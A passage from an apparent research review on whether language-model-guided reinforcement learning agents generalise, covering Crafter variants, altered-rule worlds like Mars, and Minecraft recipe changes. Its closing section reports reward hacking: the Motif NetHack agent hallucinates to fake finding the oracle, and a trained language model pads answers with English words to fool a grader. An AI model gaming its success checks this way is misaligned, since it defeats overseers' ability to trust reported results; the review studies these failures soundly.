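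Smaller updates, rescaled rewards and freezing part of the network helped somewhat, but they also made the agents learn more slowly, or end up worse, than agents trained from scratch. Even the Oracle, which had practised from a list of valid goals, did badly with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could destroy good habits along with bad ones, so the failure is weak evidence about whether ELLM's agents had common sense.

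Another method worked better. Du and colleagues trained a new network from scratch and used the old policy only for exploration. A deep Q-network explores by taking a random action with some probability ε. They replaced half of these random actions with actions from the old policy, so the old policy chose the action in a fraction ε/2 of all steps, or one step in ten when ε is 0.2.

With this method, ELLM was the only approach that had any success on all seven tasks. Results varied widely between tasks and between the five training runs. The version of ELLM that could see its goals did best on average, but Du and colleagues gave it each task's subgoals in order, which may explain part of its lead. The version that saw no goals is the cleaner test, and it also had some success on every task.

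These agents received no advice from Codex on the new tasks, so any help had to come from the old policy or, in the goal-seeing version, from the researchers' subgoals. The agents seem to have carried over particular skills, and any broader understanding of tools they had didn't help them much. ELLM's agents had usually learned to place tables and attack cows during practice, and they then learned those two tasks reliably. They had rarely made a wood sword, and success on that task depended on how soon each agent happened to make one.

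Planting a row tests something different from chopping four trees. ELLM's captions list what is in view but not where it is, so they can't describe a row, and even a highly skilled agent couldn't have learned the task during practice. An agent that succeeds has combined an old skill with a new requirement learned from the task's reward. That is a useful result, but it doesn't show common sense, because everyday knowledge gives no reason to put these two plants side by side.

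The tree task requires agents to repeat a familiar action, which is new to them. ELLM rewards chopping a tree only once per episode, so its agents have learned to move on after the first one. Du and colleagues included the task to test whether an agent that can see its goals is easier to redirect. If an agent without goals leaves after chopping one tree, it may just be following a habit learned from its old reward, even if it has learned what trees are for.

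None of the seven tasks tests caution, because success depends only on the result.

### Housekeep and the limits of a close match

In Housekeep, Du and colleagues let agents practise for four million steps, then fine-tuned them on the correct placements for one million more. During practice, ELLM led in three of the four tasks and did best where the language model judged placements well.

With fine-tuning, ELLM matched or beat the other methods, especially where practice had already gone well. But the agents that could see their goals got worse each time fine-tuning began. Du and colleagues suggest that this happened because the program turns all the goals into a single embedding, so changing one goal changes the whole embedding and the agent has to relearn what it means.

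Another test trained a new network from scratch, using the old policy to explore. ELLM again matched or beat the other methods, but agents pretrained to seek novelty came closer to it than they had with fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning probably succeeded in Housekeep because the room and the objects stayed the same, and only the source of the reward changed, from the language model's suggestions about where things belong to people's opinions. The result is good evidence that the suggestions were close enough to people's opinions to be useful, but it doesn't show that the agent could tidy a room it had never seen.

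A harder test could use the lamp and the lantern, which both appear in the first task. Researchers could leave the lantern out of training, switch off the language model, and see whether the agent puts the lantern where lamps go. They would need a baseline agent that gets the same captions but no advice, because the words "lamp" and "lantern" may have similar embeddings even without advice.

### Making the game easier

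Blüml and colleagues made Atari games easier, so that added difficulty couldn't explain an agent's failure. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the cars stand still. In *Frostbite*, the floating ice blocks stop drifting. In *Kangaroo*, a mother trying to reach her child no longer faces monkeys and falling coconuts. Other variations change only colours, or move the shields in *Space Invaders* by up to three pixels.

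To check that people found the altered games no harder than the originals, Blüml and colleagues ran an online study of 15 games with one variation each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Scores rose in 13 of the games, dramatically in 11. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the change sent police cars after the player but also increased the rewards, and fell more in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which had a new maze.

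IMPALA held up best among the standard image-based agents, but it still lost more than half of its performance relative to random play in 10 of the 15 games. The others lost even more. Agents given a list of objects instead of an image coped with new colours but still failed after most changes to the gameplay.

The contrast is large, though the study's design exaggerates it. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 games partly because most agents had already done badly on the variations. People also played the altered version last, after half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' policies were fixed. A large drop can also still leave a high score. IMPALA's average score across a wider set of variations remained above the level of expert human players.

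The clearest shortcut is in *Pong*, where agents follow the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Maps of the image regions that influence the agent would not have been enough to reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be watching the ball. Blüml and colleagues also report that agents in *Kangaroo* prioritize fighting enemies over rescuing the child. In other games, a drop in performance alone doesn't identify a shortcut, because an agent that has never seen a stationary car may fail just because the image is unfamiliar.

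None of these agents had language-model guidance, so the study doesn't show how guided agents would behave, but its method would be easy to apply to Crafter. Researchers could stop the cows from moving, remove the skeletons or make it permanently day. If a guided agent starved beside a motionless cow, it had probably learned to respond to movement rather than food.

CrafterOOD already includes one simplification of this kind, and its agents did better than the Atari ones. PPO agents trained in ordinary Crafter improved from 10.3 to 11.3 in the easiest world. But agents trained in that world scored 13.1 to 14.6 there, so the agents from ordinary Crafter gained only part of the possible improvement.

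### Moving to another game

A Crafter policy can't play NetHack without changes, because its network takes Crafter's images as input and outputs only Crafter's actions. Language-model agents can at least attempt a new game because they read and write text. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helped such agents with easier and harder tasks in the same environment, but the benefits carried over less well to unseen environments. Transfer was weaker when the new environment needed different background knowledge or had different observations and actions.

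An agent with common sense may still fail in another game because the controls are unfamiliar. Testing agents on a family of small games with shared controls would reduce this problem. XLand-MiniGrid is one candidate, and *ARM-FM* (2025) uses it to test how well agents generalise after training on rewards that language models specified.

### Switching off the guidance

If the language model still advises the agent in a new world, good behaviour may come from the new advice. *CrafText Benchmark* (2025), for example, tests agents in a Crafter-like world on reworded instructions. In one version, GPT-4 turns each instruction into a plan before the agent acts, so GPT-4 may be handling most of the new wording.

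An older experiment shows how misleading it can be to test an agent only with its guide present. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent learned to find a goal by following a teacher that was not a language model. It then succeeded in a larger world of nine rooms, with goals it had never seen, but only when the teacher was there. Gradually raising the probability of hiding the teacher during training, from 0.25 to 1, taught the agent to find goals on its own.

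Nourzad and Joe-Wong likewise warn that relying heavily on a language model can leave an agent less able to adapt if the model becomes unavailable. Recent studies test parts of this claim.

Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, gave agents hints in BabyAI, a set of small grid-world tasks. A separate input indicated whether a hint was available. In the hardest task, the success rate was 29.5 per cent with a hint every five steps, 18.9 per cent with one every ten, and 17.2 per cent for PPO without hints. The steep fall when hints were less frequent suggests that agents relied on them as they acted, though fewer hints during training may also have taught them less. Because training already included steps without hints, Jain and Grossmann could have turned the hints off afterwards and measured the difference, but they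 report no such test.

Outside games, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) describes agents that defend computer networks. Their guidance stopped at episode 64, and they went on learning alone. The better of two guided versions earned an average reward of about 68 after the switch, a level the unguided baseline didn't reach until about episode 4,800. Early advice can evidently have a lasting benefit, but here the benefit was faster learning in an unchanged environment, not a higher final reward.

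Two other studies remove a larger model, although their agents are themselves language models. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, had GPT-4o explore Crafter and trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the results. After training, the small model could perform 15 of the game's 22 skills without GPT-4o, up from 9 and the same number as GPT-4o. However, each skill test started the agent with the items it needed, and the game was the same as in training.

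*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova et al., 2026) went further by starting with tiny networks that had no prior training on text. The networks imitated a large model's successful games and then practised alone. In Crafter, the agent averaged 14.3 achievements by the end of training, compared with 12 for the model it had imitated, but these games were part of its training. In a set of household tasks, the agents also beat their expert on tasks held back for testing, which is closer to the evidence needed to support claims of common sense. But the new tasks came from the same six families as the training tasks, and the agents could still ask a language model what a task required.

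None of these studies takes an agent trained with language-model guidance, switches the guidance off, and compares it with a matched baseline in a changed open world. Such a test needs no new technology. Researchers could train a guided agent and a no-language baseline until both respond foolishly to the same share of dangers in ordinary Crafter. They would then put both into CrafterOOD's harder worlds with no advice, and calculate

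D = (G_new − G_old) − (B_new − B_old)

Here G and B are the rates of foolish responses for the guided agent and the baseline, in the new world and the old one. Suppose both rates are 15 per cent in ordinary Crafter, and rise to 22 per cent for the guided agent and 35 per cent for the baseline when cows are scarce and zombies common. D is 7 − 20, or −13 percentage points, which favours the guided agent.

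Agents such as AdaRefiner's would first need to practise without their subgoals. Researchers could hide the subgoals more and more often, as the 2017 experiment did with its teacher. Testing the guided agent again with its advice switched back on would show how much of its good behaviour still depends on the language model.

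## Changing the rules and the appearance of things

In CrafterOOD's hardest worlds, cows are scarce and zombies are common, but cows are still food and lava still kills. An agent that has learned Crafter's rules thoroughly can look sensible there without being able to cope with anything stranger. Changing the rules is a harder test. If cows shoot arrows, an agent's old expectations about cows mislead it, and its mistakes show what it was relying on.

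In the ordinary game, everyday knowledge, memorised recipes and practised habits mostly lead to the same actions. All three help in a familiar world but mislead an agent in an unfamiliar one, and good sense includes noticing the difference. For example, a sensible newcomer might drink from a poisonous lake once but wouldn't keep doing it.

### How soon an agent should change its mind

One failure rarely proves that the rules have changed. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) calculated how much evidence should be enough to conclude that they have in a small text game. A locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally works four times out of five, but a few chests have a changed lock that only the hammer opens. Every failed attempt produces the same message, so the player can't tell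 from it whether the attempt was unlucky or the lock has changed.

If ν is the share of chests with a changed lock, the probability that this lock has changed after the key has failed k times is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

With ν at 0.05, π is 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. If the player has one attempt left, the key works with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better once π exceeds 0.44. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

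Misjudging lava can kill the agent. Suppose a shortcut across lava gains the agent half an achievement and dying loses it five. If q is the probability that the lava is harmless, crossing is worthwhile only when 0.5q is greater than 5(1 − q), or when q is above about 0.91. An agent that never tests harmless lava may therefore be behaving sensibly. A fair test has to give the agent a safe way to learn that the lava is harmless, such as seeing a zombie walk across it unhurt.

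### Renaming, new recipes and reversed facts

Researchers can alter a game in several ways, which test different things:

| Change | Example | What it mainly tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename objects | The text calls lava "dax", but it still kills | Whether the agent or its adviser relies on familiar words | The game may be recognisable from its structure |
| Change recipes | A table needs diamonds instead of wood | Reliance on memorised game knowledge | Any player has to rediscover the recipe, which takes time |
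| Reverse everyday facts | Water kills and lava is drinkable | Whether the agent revises reasonable expectations | Early mistakes are not foolish |

For an agent that sees only images, changing how an object looks is equivalent to renaming it. Making the object's appearance misleading is a more severe change than making it unfamiliar, as human players found in Dubey and colleagues' experiment.

Language models may recognise a famous game even after it is renamed. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes tests in which language models played disguised versions of simple games. In one version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The models often identified the original game from the rules alone. They did so much less often when the disguise was more elaborate, but mostly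 played just as well. A model that plays equally well after renaming may therefore have recognised the game, or it may not have needed to.

Reversing facts is easiest to see in *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the rules are objects the player can move. For example, the player can push the words "WALL IS STOP" out of line and then walk through walls. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the game in *Code over Words* because players can't rely on fixed beliefs, such as that skulls are dangerous. According to Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the language models in that study kept acting on the familiar rules. But the current rules are on the screen, so the game tests whether a player can apply a strange rule much more than whether the player can discover one.

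### How Mars keeps its worlds playable

Mars, the modified version of Crafter by Tang and colleagues, leaves the player to discover the rules. Its worlds combine up to three kinds of change:

- **Terrain:** where things are found, and whether walking on them is possible, healthy or deadly.
- **Survival:** how creatures behave, and what eating or drinking does to the player.
- **Task dependencies:** what each material yields, which tool it requires, and what tables and furnaces need.

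In the world with only survival changes, cows shoot arrows and zombies are harmless and edible. In the world with only task changes, grass yields wood and stone yields diamonds. Trees yield stone, but only to a player with an iron pickaxe, and a table costs two diamonds. With all three kinds of change, the player can safely drink lava but dies from walking into water.

Random changes could easily make a game impossible. If chopping wood required a wood pickaxe, the player could never get either. A program therefore searches each world's chain of requirements for deadlocks and checks that the player can reach every material. It also simulates unlocking all the achievements to make sure the world contains enough of everything. Any player stat that can fall, such as health, must also have a way to rise. Mars adds no new objects, and it keeps Crafter's 22 achievements so that results are comparable.

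Tang and colleagues also invited skilled Crafter players to try the seven test worlds. After five practice episodes, these players earned rewards of 16 to 18, where unlocking every achievement is worth 22. People who already know the controls and the list of achievements can evidently learn these worlds within a few games.

You can't tell from a drop in reward in Mars which kind of knowledge failed, because many of its worlds mix the interventions. The task changes alter recipes, but making stone yield diamonds also makes appearances misleading. No world reverses a single everyday danger while keeping everything else the same.

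### What the retrained agent reveals

Tang and colleagues compared several systems in the seven altered worlds and in ordinary Crafter. One was ReAct, a language-model agent that writes out its reasoning between actions and here used GPT-4. They also trained DreamerV3 separately in each world for a million steps, and tested the version trained in ordinary Crafter in the altered worlds. An appendix adds results for ELLM. The table gives each system's average reward and, in brackets, that reward as a share of what the system earned in ordinary Crafter.

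| What changes | DreamerV3, retrained in each world | DreamerV3, trained in Crafter | ReAct | ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Terrain | 9.3 (81%) | 5.3 (46%) | 7.4 (96%) | 4.0 (80%) |
| Survival | 8.6 (75%) | 6.4 (56%) | 6.4 (83%) | 4.6 (92%) |
| Tasks | 8.8 (77%) | 3.0 (26%) | 5.0 (65%) | 3.3 (66%) |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1 (62%) | 3.8 (33%) | 6.7 (87%) | 2.5 (50%) |
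| Terrain and tasks | 6.6 (57%) | 3.5 (30%) | 4.8 (62%) | 4.1 (82%) |
| Survival and tasks | 9.6 (83%) | 2.2 (19%) | 1.5 (19%) | 2.4 (48%) |
| All three | 5.1 (44%) | 1.2 (10%) | 0.7 (9%) | 1.0 (20%) |

ReAct's fall from 7.7 to 0.7 suggests that GPT-4's knowledge misled it, but the altered worlds may also be harder for any agent. The retrained DreamerV3 helps to estimate this added difficulty because it starts in each world with no expectations about cows or lava. It kept 44 per cent of its reward with all three changes, so the added difficulty probably explains a good part of ReAct's loss, but not all of it.

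The contrast is clearer in the world with survival and task changes, where DreamerV3 kept 83 per cent of its reward and ReAct only 19 per cent. DreamerV3 starts without expectations about the world, and its Crafter score rose from 14.2 to 15.9 per cent, perhaps because a tree there yields a diamond half the time, with no tools needed.

In four of the seven altered worlds, though, ReAct kept a larger share of its reward than the retrained DreamerV3 did. ReAct's knowledge was a serious handicap only in worlds that included task changes. It coped fairly well with cows that shoot and zombies that can be eaten.

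The comparison is unfair. DreamerV3 practised for a million steps in each world, while ReAct had no training there and could remember only its last ten or so steps. ReAct received exact names and coordinates instead of images, and was told that some of the game's mechanics differed from Minecraft's. The averages cover 20 games for DreamerV3 and nine for ReAct. Comparing percentages also assumes that difficulty reduces every agent's reward in proportion, which is only a convenient assumption.

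The DreamerV3 that had trained in Crafter is in one respect a better comparison for ReAct, because both entered the altered worlds with assumptions learned elsewhere. In the two worlds where ReAct did worst, the two agents kept almost the same share of their reward. Earlier training can evidently mislead an agent without a language model just as badly. When only the terrain changed, however, ReAct kept 96 per cent of its reward and this DreamerV3 kept 46 per cent.

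One wrong expectation can also ruin a game. In ordinary Crafter, a player turns to face a lake by stepping towards it, and the water blocks the step. In the world with all three changes, the same step kills the player. An agent could understand every other rule and still earn almost nothing, so researchers should record the cause of each death as well as the reward.

PPO, the other agent in the study that does not use language, is not a useful control because it earned only 1.9 in ordinary Crafter, about as much as random play.

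### Discovering a rule and using it

Tang and colleagues wrote the rules of the world into ReAct's instructions to test whether it was failing to discover the rules or failing to use them. With survival and task changes, its score rose from 1.3 to 9.2 per cent and its reward from 1.5 to 4.9, so most of the failure came from not discovering the rules. But ReAct with written rules reached 11.6 per cent and a reward of 7.9 in ordinary Crafter, so GPT-4 still had some trouble applying counterintuitive rules.

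They also tried the opposite, giving ReAct correct information about ordinary Crafter. In ordinary Crafter, reward barely changed, rising from 7.7 to 7.9. In the world with task changes, it fell from 5.0 to 1.8, a gap of about 4.4 standard errors. This is the most direct evidence in the study that knowledge of the familiar game can do harm. GPT-4 correctly answered 81 per cent of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter, so it already had much of that knowledge, and the added information may have done harm mainly by making the old rules more prominent.

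Another of their systems, Induction from Reflection, makes GPT-4 stop after each subgoal and write down any rules it has noticed. After five episodes, its list covered at most about 28 per cent of the world's true rules, and at most 68 per cent of the rules it wrote were right. GPT-4 graded the rules, so both figures are approximate. Rules about terrain were the easiest to find and rules about tasks the hardest.

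The paper's examples suggest two reasons for the low coverage. GPT-4 didn't try to mine diamonds without an iron pickaxe, so it was unlikely to learn that bare hands were enough. When it did mine one by accident and received coal, it still recorded that mining a diamond yields a diamond. In another example, GPT-4 had noted that a table requires two diamonds, but then made a new plan that began with gathering wood.

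Other failures reveal less about common sense. In one case the player's water level was down to one out of nine, but trying to drink from a lake had no effect because players in that world must carry a sapling to drink. Everyday knowledge wouldn't help a player guess this rule, but a sensible player would still stop repeating the attempt and try something else.

### Changed recipes in Minecraft

Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, changed Minecraft's crafting recipes and compared two language-model agents. VOYAGER, an earlier system, writes programs to play the game and relies heavily on its language model's prior knowledge of Minecraft. ADAM works out the recipes by experiment. Its actions have letters instead of names, so it can't guess what they do. After ADAM has tried an action several times, its language model suggests which items the action requires. ADAM then removes those items one at a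 time and repeats the action. If it can still make planks without a crafting table, for example, it concludes that the table isn't required.

The table shows the average number of steps to reach each goal, with the number of successes in three attempts.

| Goal | VOYAGER, ordinary recipes | VOYAGER, changed recipes | ADAM, ordinary recipes | ADAM, changed recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 (3/3) | 95 (2/3) | 23 (3/3) | 28 (3/3) |
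| Stone tool | 10 (3/3) | 152 (2/3) | 33 (3/3) | 52 (3/3) |
| Iron tool | 27 (3/3) | Never (0/3) | 53 (3/3) | 94 (3/3) |
| Diamond | 113 (2/3) | Never (0/3) | 68 (3/3) | 109 (2/3) |

VOYAGER's knowledge made it almost three times as fast as ADAM at the first goal, but it became slower than ADAM when the recipes changed. VOYAGER then took about twelve times as long as before to make a wooden tool, while ADAM took only about 1.2 times as long. ADAM's slowdown roughly shows how much harder the new recipes were, much as the retrained DreamerV3 does for Mars.

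Three attempts are very few, although a rise from 8 steps to 95 is too large to dismiss. The bigger problem is that VOYAGER kept receiving the game's detailed error messages, which list missing ingredients and, as Yu and Lu acknowledge, may not have matched the new recipes. Wrong information from the game, rather than reliance on old recipes, may therefore explain some of VOYAGER's failure.

A smaller experiment in the same study avoids this problem. Yu and Lu trained the language model Llama 2 on Minecraft recipes and used it to suggest what ADAM's actions required. In the ordinary game, this training raised the number of actions that ADAM worked out correctly from 23 to 27 out of 35. With changed recipes, where what Llama 2 had learned was no longer true, the number went from 16 to 15.

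Agents can also correct faulty knowledge as they act. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) describes an agent that stores its recipes in a separate memory and corrects them based only on whether each attempt succeeded.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, applied a similar idea to Mars. Their agent uses a language model to predict whether an action will succeed, compares the predictions with what happens, and turns the lessons into short pieces of code. If the code later contradicts the language model's prediction, the agent follows the code. This prevents the agent from writing down a new rule and then ignoring it, as GPT-4 did with the table.

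WALL-E 2.0 averaged a reward of 6.7 across the seven altered worlds, compared with 5.5 for Induction from Reflection and 7.9 for the retrained DreamerV3. It used 5,600 steps of experience, while DreamerV3 used a million. In the world with survival changes it earned 13.8, more than the 9.5 it earned in ordinary Crafter, which again suggests that the altered world is easier for a player who discovers that its zombies are harmless and edible.

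With all three changes, it earned only 1.3. Zhou and colleagues think their rules are too specific to capture several interacting changes. The design may also miss some dangers because it predicts only whether an action succeeds, and a step into deadly water succeeds even though it kills the player.

### Current models in unfamiliar games

GPT-4's results in Mars date from 2024, and language models have since become much better at learning strange rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games written with hidden rules that are new or contrary to what players would expect. In one, players get promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch rather than for working hard. Players get five or ten attempts at each game and can use what they learned in earlier attempts.

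Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80.1 and GPT-6 Astra 76.2 on a common scale, based on the average of the best result from each set of attempts. The human score of 84.3 uses only the best of 21 to 30 students in each game. The top five students averaged 75.1, so Claude Opus 5.5 probably outplays most of them.

Li and colleagues also changed the characters, objects or layout between attempts but kept the underlying rules the same. Seven of nine systems improved more slowly under these changes. Claude Sonnet 5's gain per attempt fell from 4.90 points to 2.23, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Some of the weaker systems relied on a shortcut, choosing the same menu position even after the menu had changed.

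Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games with no instructions, have risen quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that none of the leading models scored more than 0.5 per cent when the benchmark came out in March. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.17 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.31 per cent.

The early failures may have been largely due to trouble perceiving the games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but it cleared every level of five text games in *DiG-bench* (2026) that imitate ARC-AGI-3 games. The imitations couldn't copy the spatial puzzles exactly, so the gap between the two results gives only a rough idea of how much perception matters. Still, it suggests that testers should check whether an agent can perceive a changed world before concluding that it can't adapt to one.

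Newer models also seem to have less trouble using an unfamiliar rule than GPT-4 did. In *Witness* (2026), Claude Opus 5 played eight puzzle games with hidden rules. A written description of the rules raised its score by 34.1 points to 97.8, and it solved every level in the test. It still lost points when it had to discover the rules itself, but it used them almost perfectly once it had them. But these puzzles are short, and a survival game gives a player many more chances to fall back on habit.

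*Reason to Play* (2026), which compares models with human players, notes that none of its games changes a rule partway through; later levels add rules but never contradict earlier ones. The games in *Learn2Play Bench* also keep their core rules fixed. Such tests measure how well a player learns strange rules from the start, but not whether it notices when a rule it has relied on stops applying.

All of these are language-model agents, so their progress doesn't show that guided agents have improved too.

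### The comparison that guided agents still need

ELLM's results in Mars come closest to a test of a guided agent in a world with altered rules. ELLM's reward fell from 5.0 in ordinary Crafter to 2.4 with survival and task changes, and to 1.0 with all three kinds of change. Tang and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to guide exploration in worlds with different rules.

That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because it didn't include a matched agent without Codex-style advice. Such an agent might have lost just as much. Tang and colleagues also don't make clear whether they retrained ELLM in each world. If they did, the fall reflects bad advice, a harder world or both. If they trained it only in Crafter, the fall might also come from habits that any Crafter agent would learn.

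A better experiment would train guided agents and baselines without language-model guidance from scratch in several kinds of world. The baselines would have the same captions and earn equally frequent rewards, but for goals that no language model had chosen. In every world, the guided agents would get the language model's advice for the unchanged world. The table shows one possible result, in achievements per episode, with invented numbers.

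| World used for training and testing | Guided agent | Matched baseline | Advantage of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 6.0 | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| Changed recipes | 5.4 | 2.8 | +2.6 |
| Reversed everyday facts | 2.3 | 2.7 | −0.4 |

Here the baseline does about equally well in every world, so the worlds are about equally hard. Guidance helps almost as much when the recipes change, but it doesn't help at all when everyday facts change. That pattern would be good evidence that the advice had helped through everyday knowledge. If the advantage disappeared in the second row, memorised recipes would be the more likely explanation. If it stayed near 3 in every row, the content of the advice would hardly matter, and the benefit would probably come from something else, such as a better order of practice.

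The key figure is the difference between the first and last advantages, 3.0 − (−0.4) = 3.4. With five training runs per agent in each world and a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs, the standard error of this difference would be √(4 × 0.8² / 5), or about 0.72. Five runs would therefore be enough to detect an effect of this size.

The test has to reverse facts that the advice mentions. ELLM's advice can't include warnings about lava, so making lava safe would barely affect its agent. Making cows poisonous would affect the agent more, because the language model would keep suggesting that the agent eat them.

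This experiment would show what kind of knowledge made the guidance useful, but not whether a trained agent can adjust when the rules change. To test that, researchers would have to train both agents in ordinary Crafter, switch off the advice, change a rule and let them keep learning. Both would start with the wrong expectation, because they would have learned from playing that lakes are safe. Researchers could then count how many times each agent repeats a harmful action before it stops, and compare that with the count for an agent that starts learning in the changed world.

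Ordinary training may leave an agent poorly prepared for such a test. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small language models on their key-and-hammer game. If a model already tried the hammer fairly often, training improved its judgement of when to switch. The probability of choosing the hammer rose from 56 to 77 per cent after two failures of a reliable key, and fell from 22 to 10 per cent after one failure. But when the examples the models had first learned from showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, the models did not learn it in any of 90 training runs. Training instead reduced their already small tendency to switch by a quarter to a half.

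More practice helped. With four or eight times as much, the agent learned to switch in the 1-in-232 case in 15 of 20 runs. When it learned, it usually did so for all nine pairs of obstacle and tool, including some for which it had hardly ever tried the alternative.

Crafter's rules never change, so an agent trained only there has little reason to learn this kind of flexibility, whether or not a language model advises it. The experiment should therefore include agents trained on a few rule changes and test them on different ones. If guided agents gave up a failing habit sooner than baselines with the same experience, that would be much better evidence of common sense than a high score in a world where the old habits still work.

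## Catching agents that exploit the reward

An agent that adapts quickly to new rules may find a flaw in its reward just as quickly. Guided agents have more ways to exploit their reward than ordinary agents, because it can depend on a language model's advice and on captions as well as on the game's own test for success. Each of these parts can look sensible even when the trained agent does something nobody intended.

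### Motif and the oracle

The best-known case comes from Motif, which rewards agents for the NetHack messages that Llama 2 prefers. In one task the agent had to find the oracle, a character in one branch of the dungeon, more than five levels down. The task gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle and nothing for getting closer. No earlier agent had made real progress without learning from human play. An agent trained on both the task's reward and Motif's succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

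When Klissarov and colleagues inspected its behaviour, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned a different route:

1. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes monsters look like other creatures.
3. It found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first.
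4. If it lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The program that tested for success went by appearances and declared the task complete.

Llama 2's preferences look harmless. It ranked some messages about killing monsters highly, along with some that offer the player a corpse to eat, and both choices are reasonable in a game where players need experience and food. These preferences probably helped the agent reach the second step, though nobody tested this. They can hardly explain the third step, because they favoured fighting, so the agent's reason to hold back came from the task's reward.

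### Why it took two rewards

An agent that trained only on the task's reward never found the trick, because it earned that reward too rarely to learn from it. An agent that trained only on Llama 2's reward was not rewarded for standing beside a monster and waiting for it to change shape. An agent that trained on both learned the skills to survive and was rewarded for using them this way. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to unwanted behaviour when an agent trains on both.

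The name somewhat understates the problem with the task's reward. The reward's test for success was faulty from the start, and agents trained on that reward alone looked well behaved only because they were too weak to get to where they could exploit the fault. One could check how much the combination matters by starting an agent next to a yellow mold and training it on the task's reward alone. If it learned to hallucinate the oracle, that would show that Llama 2's reward had only helped the original agent reach an existing loophole.

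A later account leans towards this simpler explanation. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 anecdotes about machine-learning systems that surprised their developers, and they describe the oracle case as a familiar kind of exploit by a more competent agent. Earlier algorithms missed it, on this account, because they explored less deeply and rarely met the unusual game mechanics involved. (They give the success rate as 40 per cent, while the original paper gives about 30.)

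Klissarov and colleagues also reworded Llama 2's prompt while keeping its meaning very similar, and the new agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. A team that started with the second prompt might never have discovered the loophole. When the task was to maximise the game's score, the choice of prompt made no significant difference, perhaps because there are many ways to score points but only a few ways to trigger the oracle reward.

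The loophole may also explain part of a result about model size. Agents found the oracle much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than with the smaller versions. If those agents used the original prompt, they mostly "found" the oracle by hallucinating it, and the larger model's apparent advantage came partly from leading agents to the exploit more often.

Klissarov and colleagues then corrected the task so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still made progress with both rewards, but its success rate was lower than before. With Llama 2's reward alone, it did only slightly better than the baselines. The method can therefore learn the intended task, although the original agent would have scored close to zero under the corrected rule.

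### Errors in a learned captioner

ELLM's captions of the agent's actions were exact in the main experiments, but a robot or an unfamiliar game would need a learned captioner, which can make mistakes. Du and colleagues trained one for Crafter on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. It used successive images and changes in the player's possessions and visible objects to write sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood."

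The captioner may misdescribe an event, or the program may fail to match a correct description with the goal. Chopping grass shows the second problem. People had described its result, collecting a sapling, which sounds little like "chop grass", and the program missed the achievement 100 per cent of the time. Its average false-negative rate was only 11 per cent, so a low average can hide a skill for which the agent has no chance of earning reward. If that average covered 20 achievements, chopping grass alone would account for 5 of the 11 points.

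The program also gave rewards for things that hadn't happened, often when two achievements shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". The lower similarity threshold used with this captioner allows more of these false matches. An agent that collects wood might earn the reward for collecting stone. If the program also ticks "collect stone" off the list, actually collecting stone will earn nothing for the rest of the episode.

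Over three training runs, ELLM explored less well with this captioner, but still fairly well. The main reason is probably that Du and colleagues used the captioner only when an action had succeeded, so the agent couldn't get a false reward for a failed action. The captioner also often confused actions that were related and useful, and the agent could be rewarded for each goal only once per episode. Real captioners may do more damage, because a robot would have to detect success for itself, and this captioner got information from the game about the agent's possessions and nearby objects.

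### Advice that never comes

Codex makes the opposite mistake by failing to suggest making a wood pickaxe, which leaves a useful action unrewarded. An agent must make a wood pickaxe before it can collect or use stone, coal, iron or diamonds, so half of Crafter's 22 achievements require one, counting the pickaxe itself.

The two faults can also combine. An ELLM agent without a pickaxe can earn reward for hitting a rock but not for making a pickaxe, though such rewards were rare in practice.

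A result from language-model training helps show when missing rewards do lasting harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a grading program that rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, so the fault mainly delayed its learning. Another got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words, which is itself an exploit. But if a grading program rejects every answer in a subject, the model gets no useful signal there and can at best stop improving. The missing pickaxe resembles the rejected subject, because no change in the agent's behaviour will make Codex suggest one.

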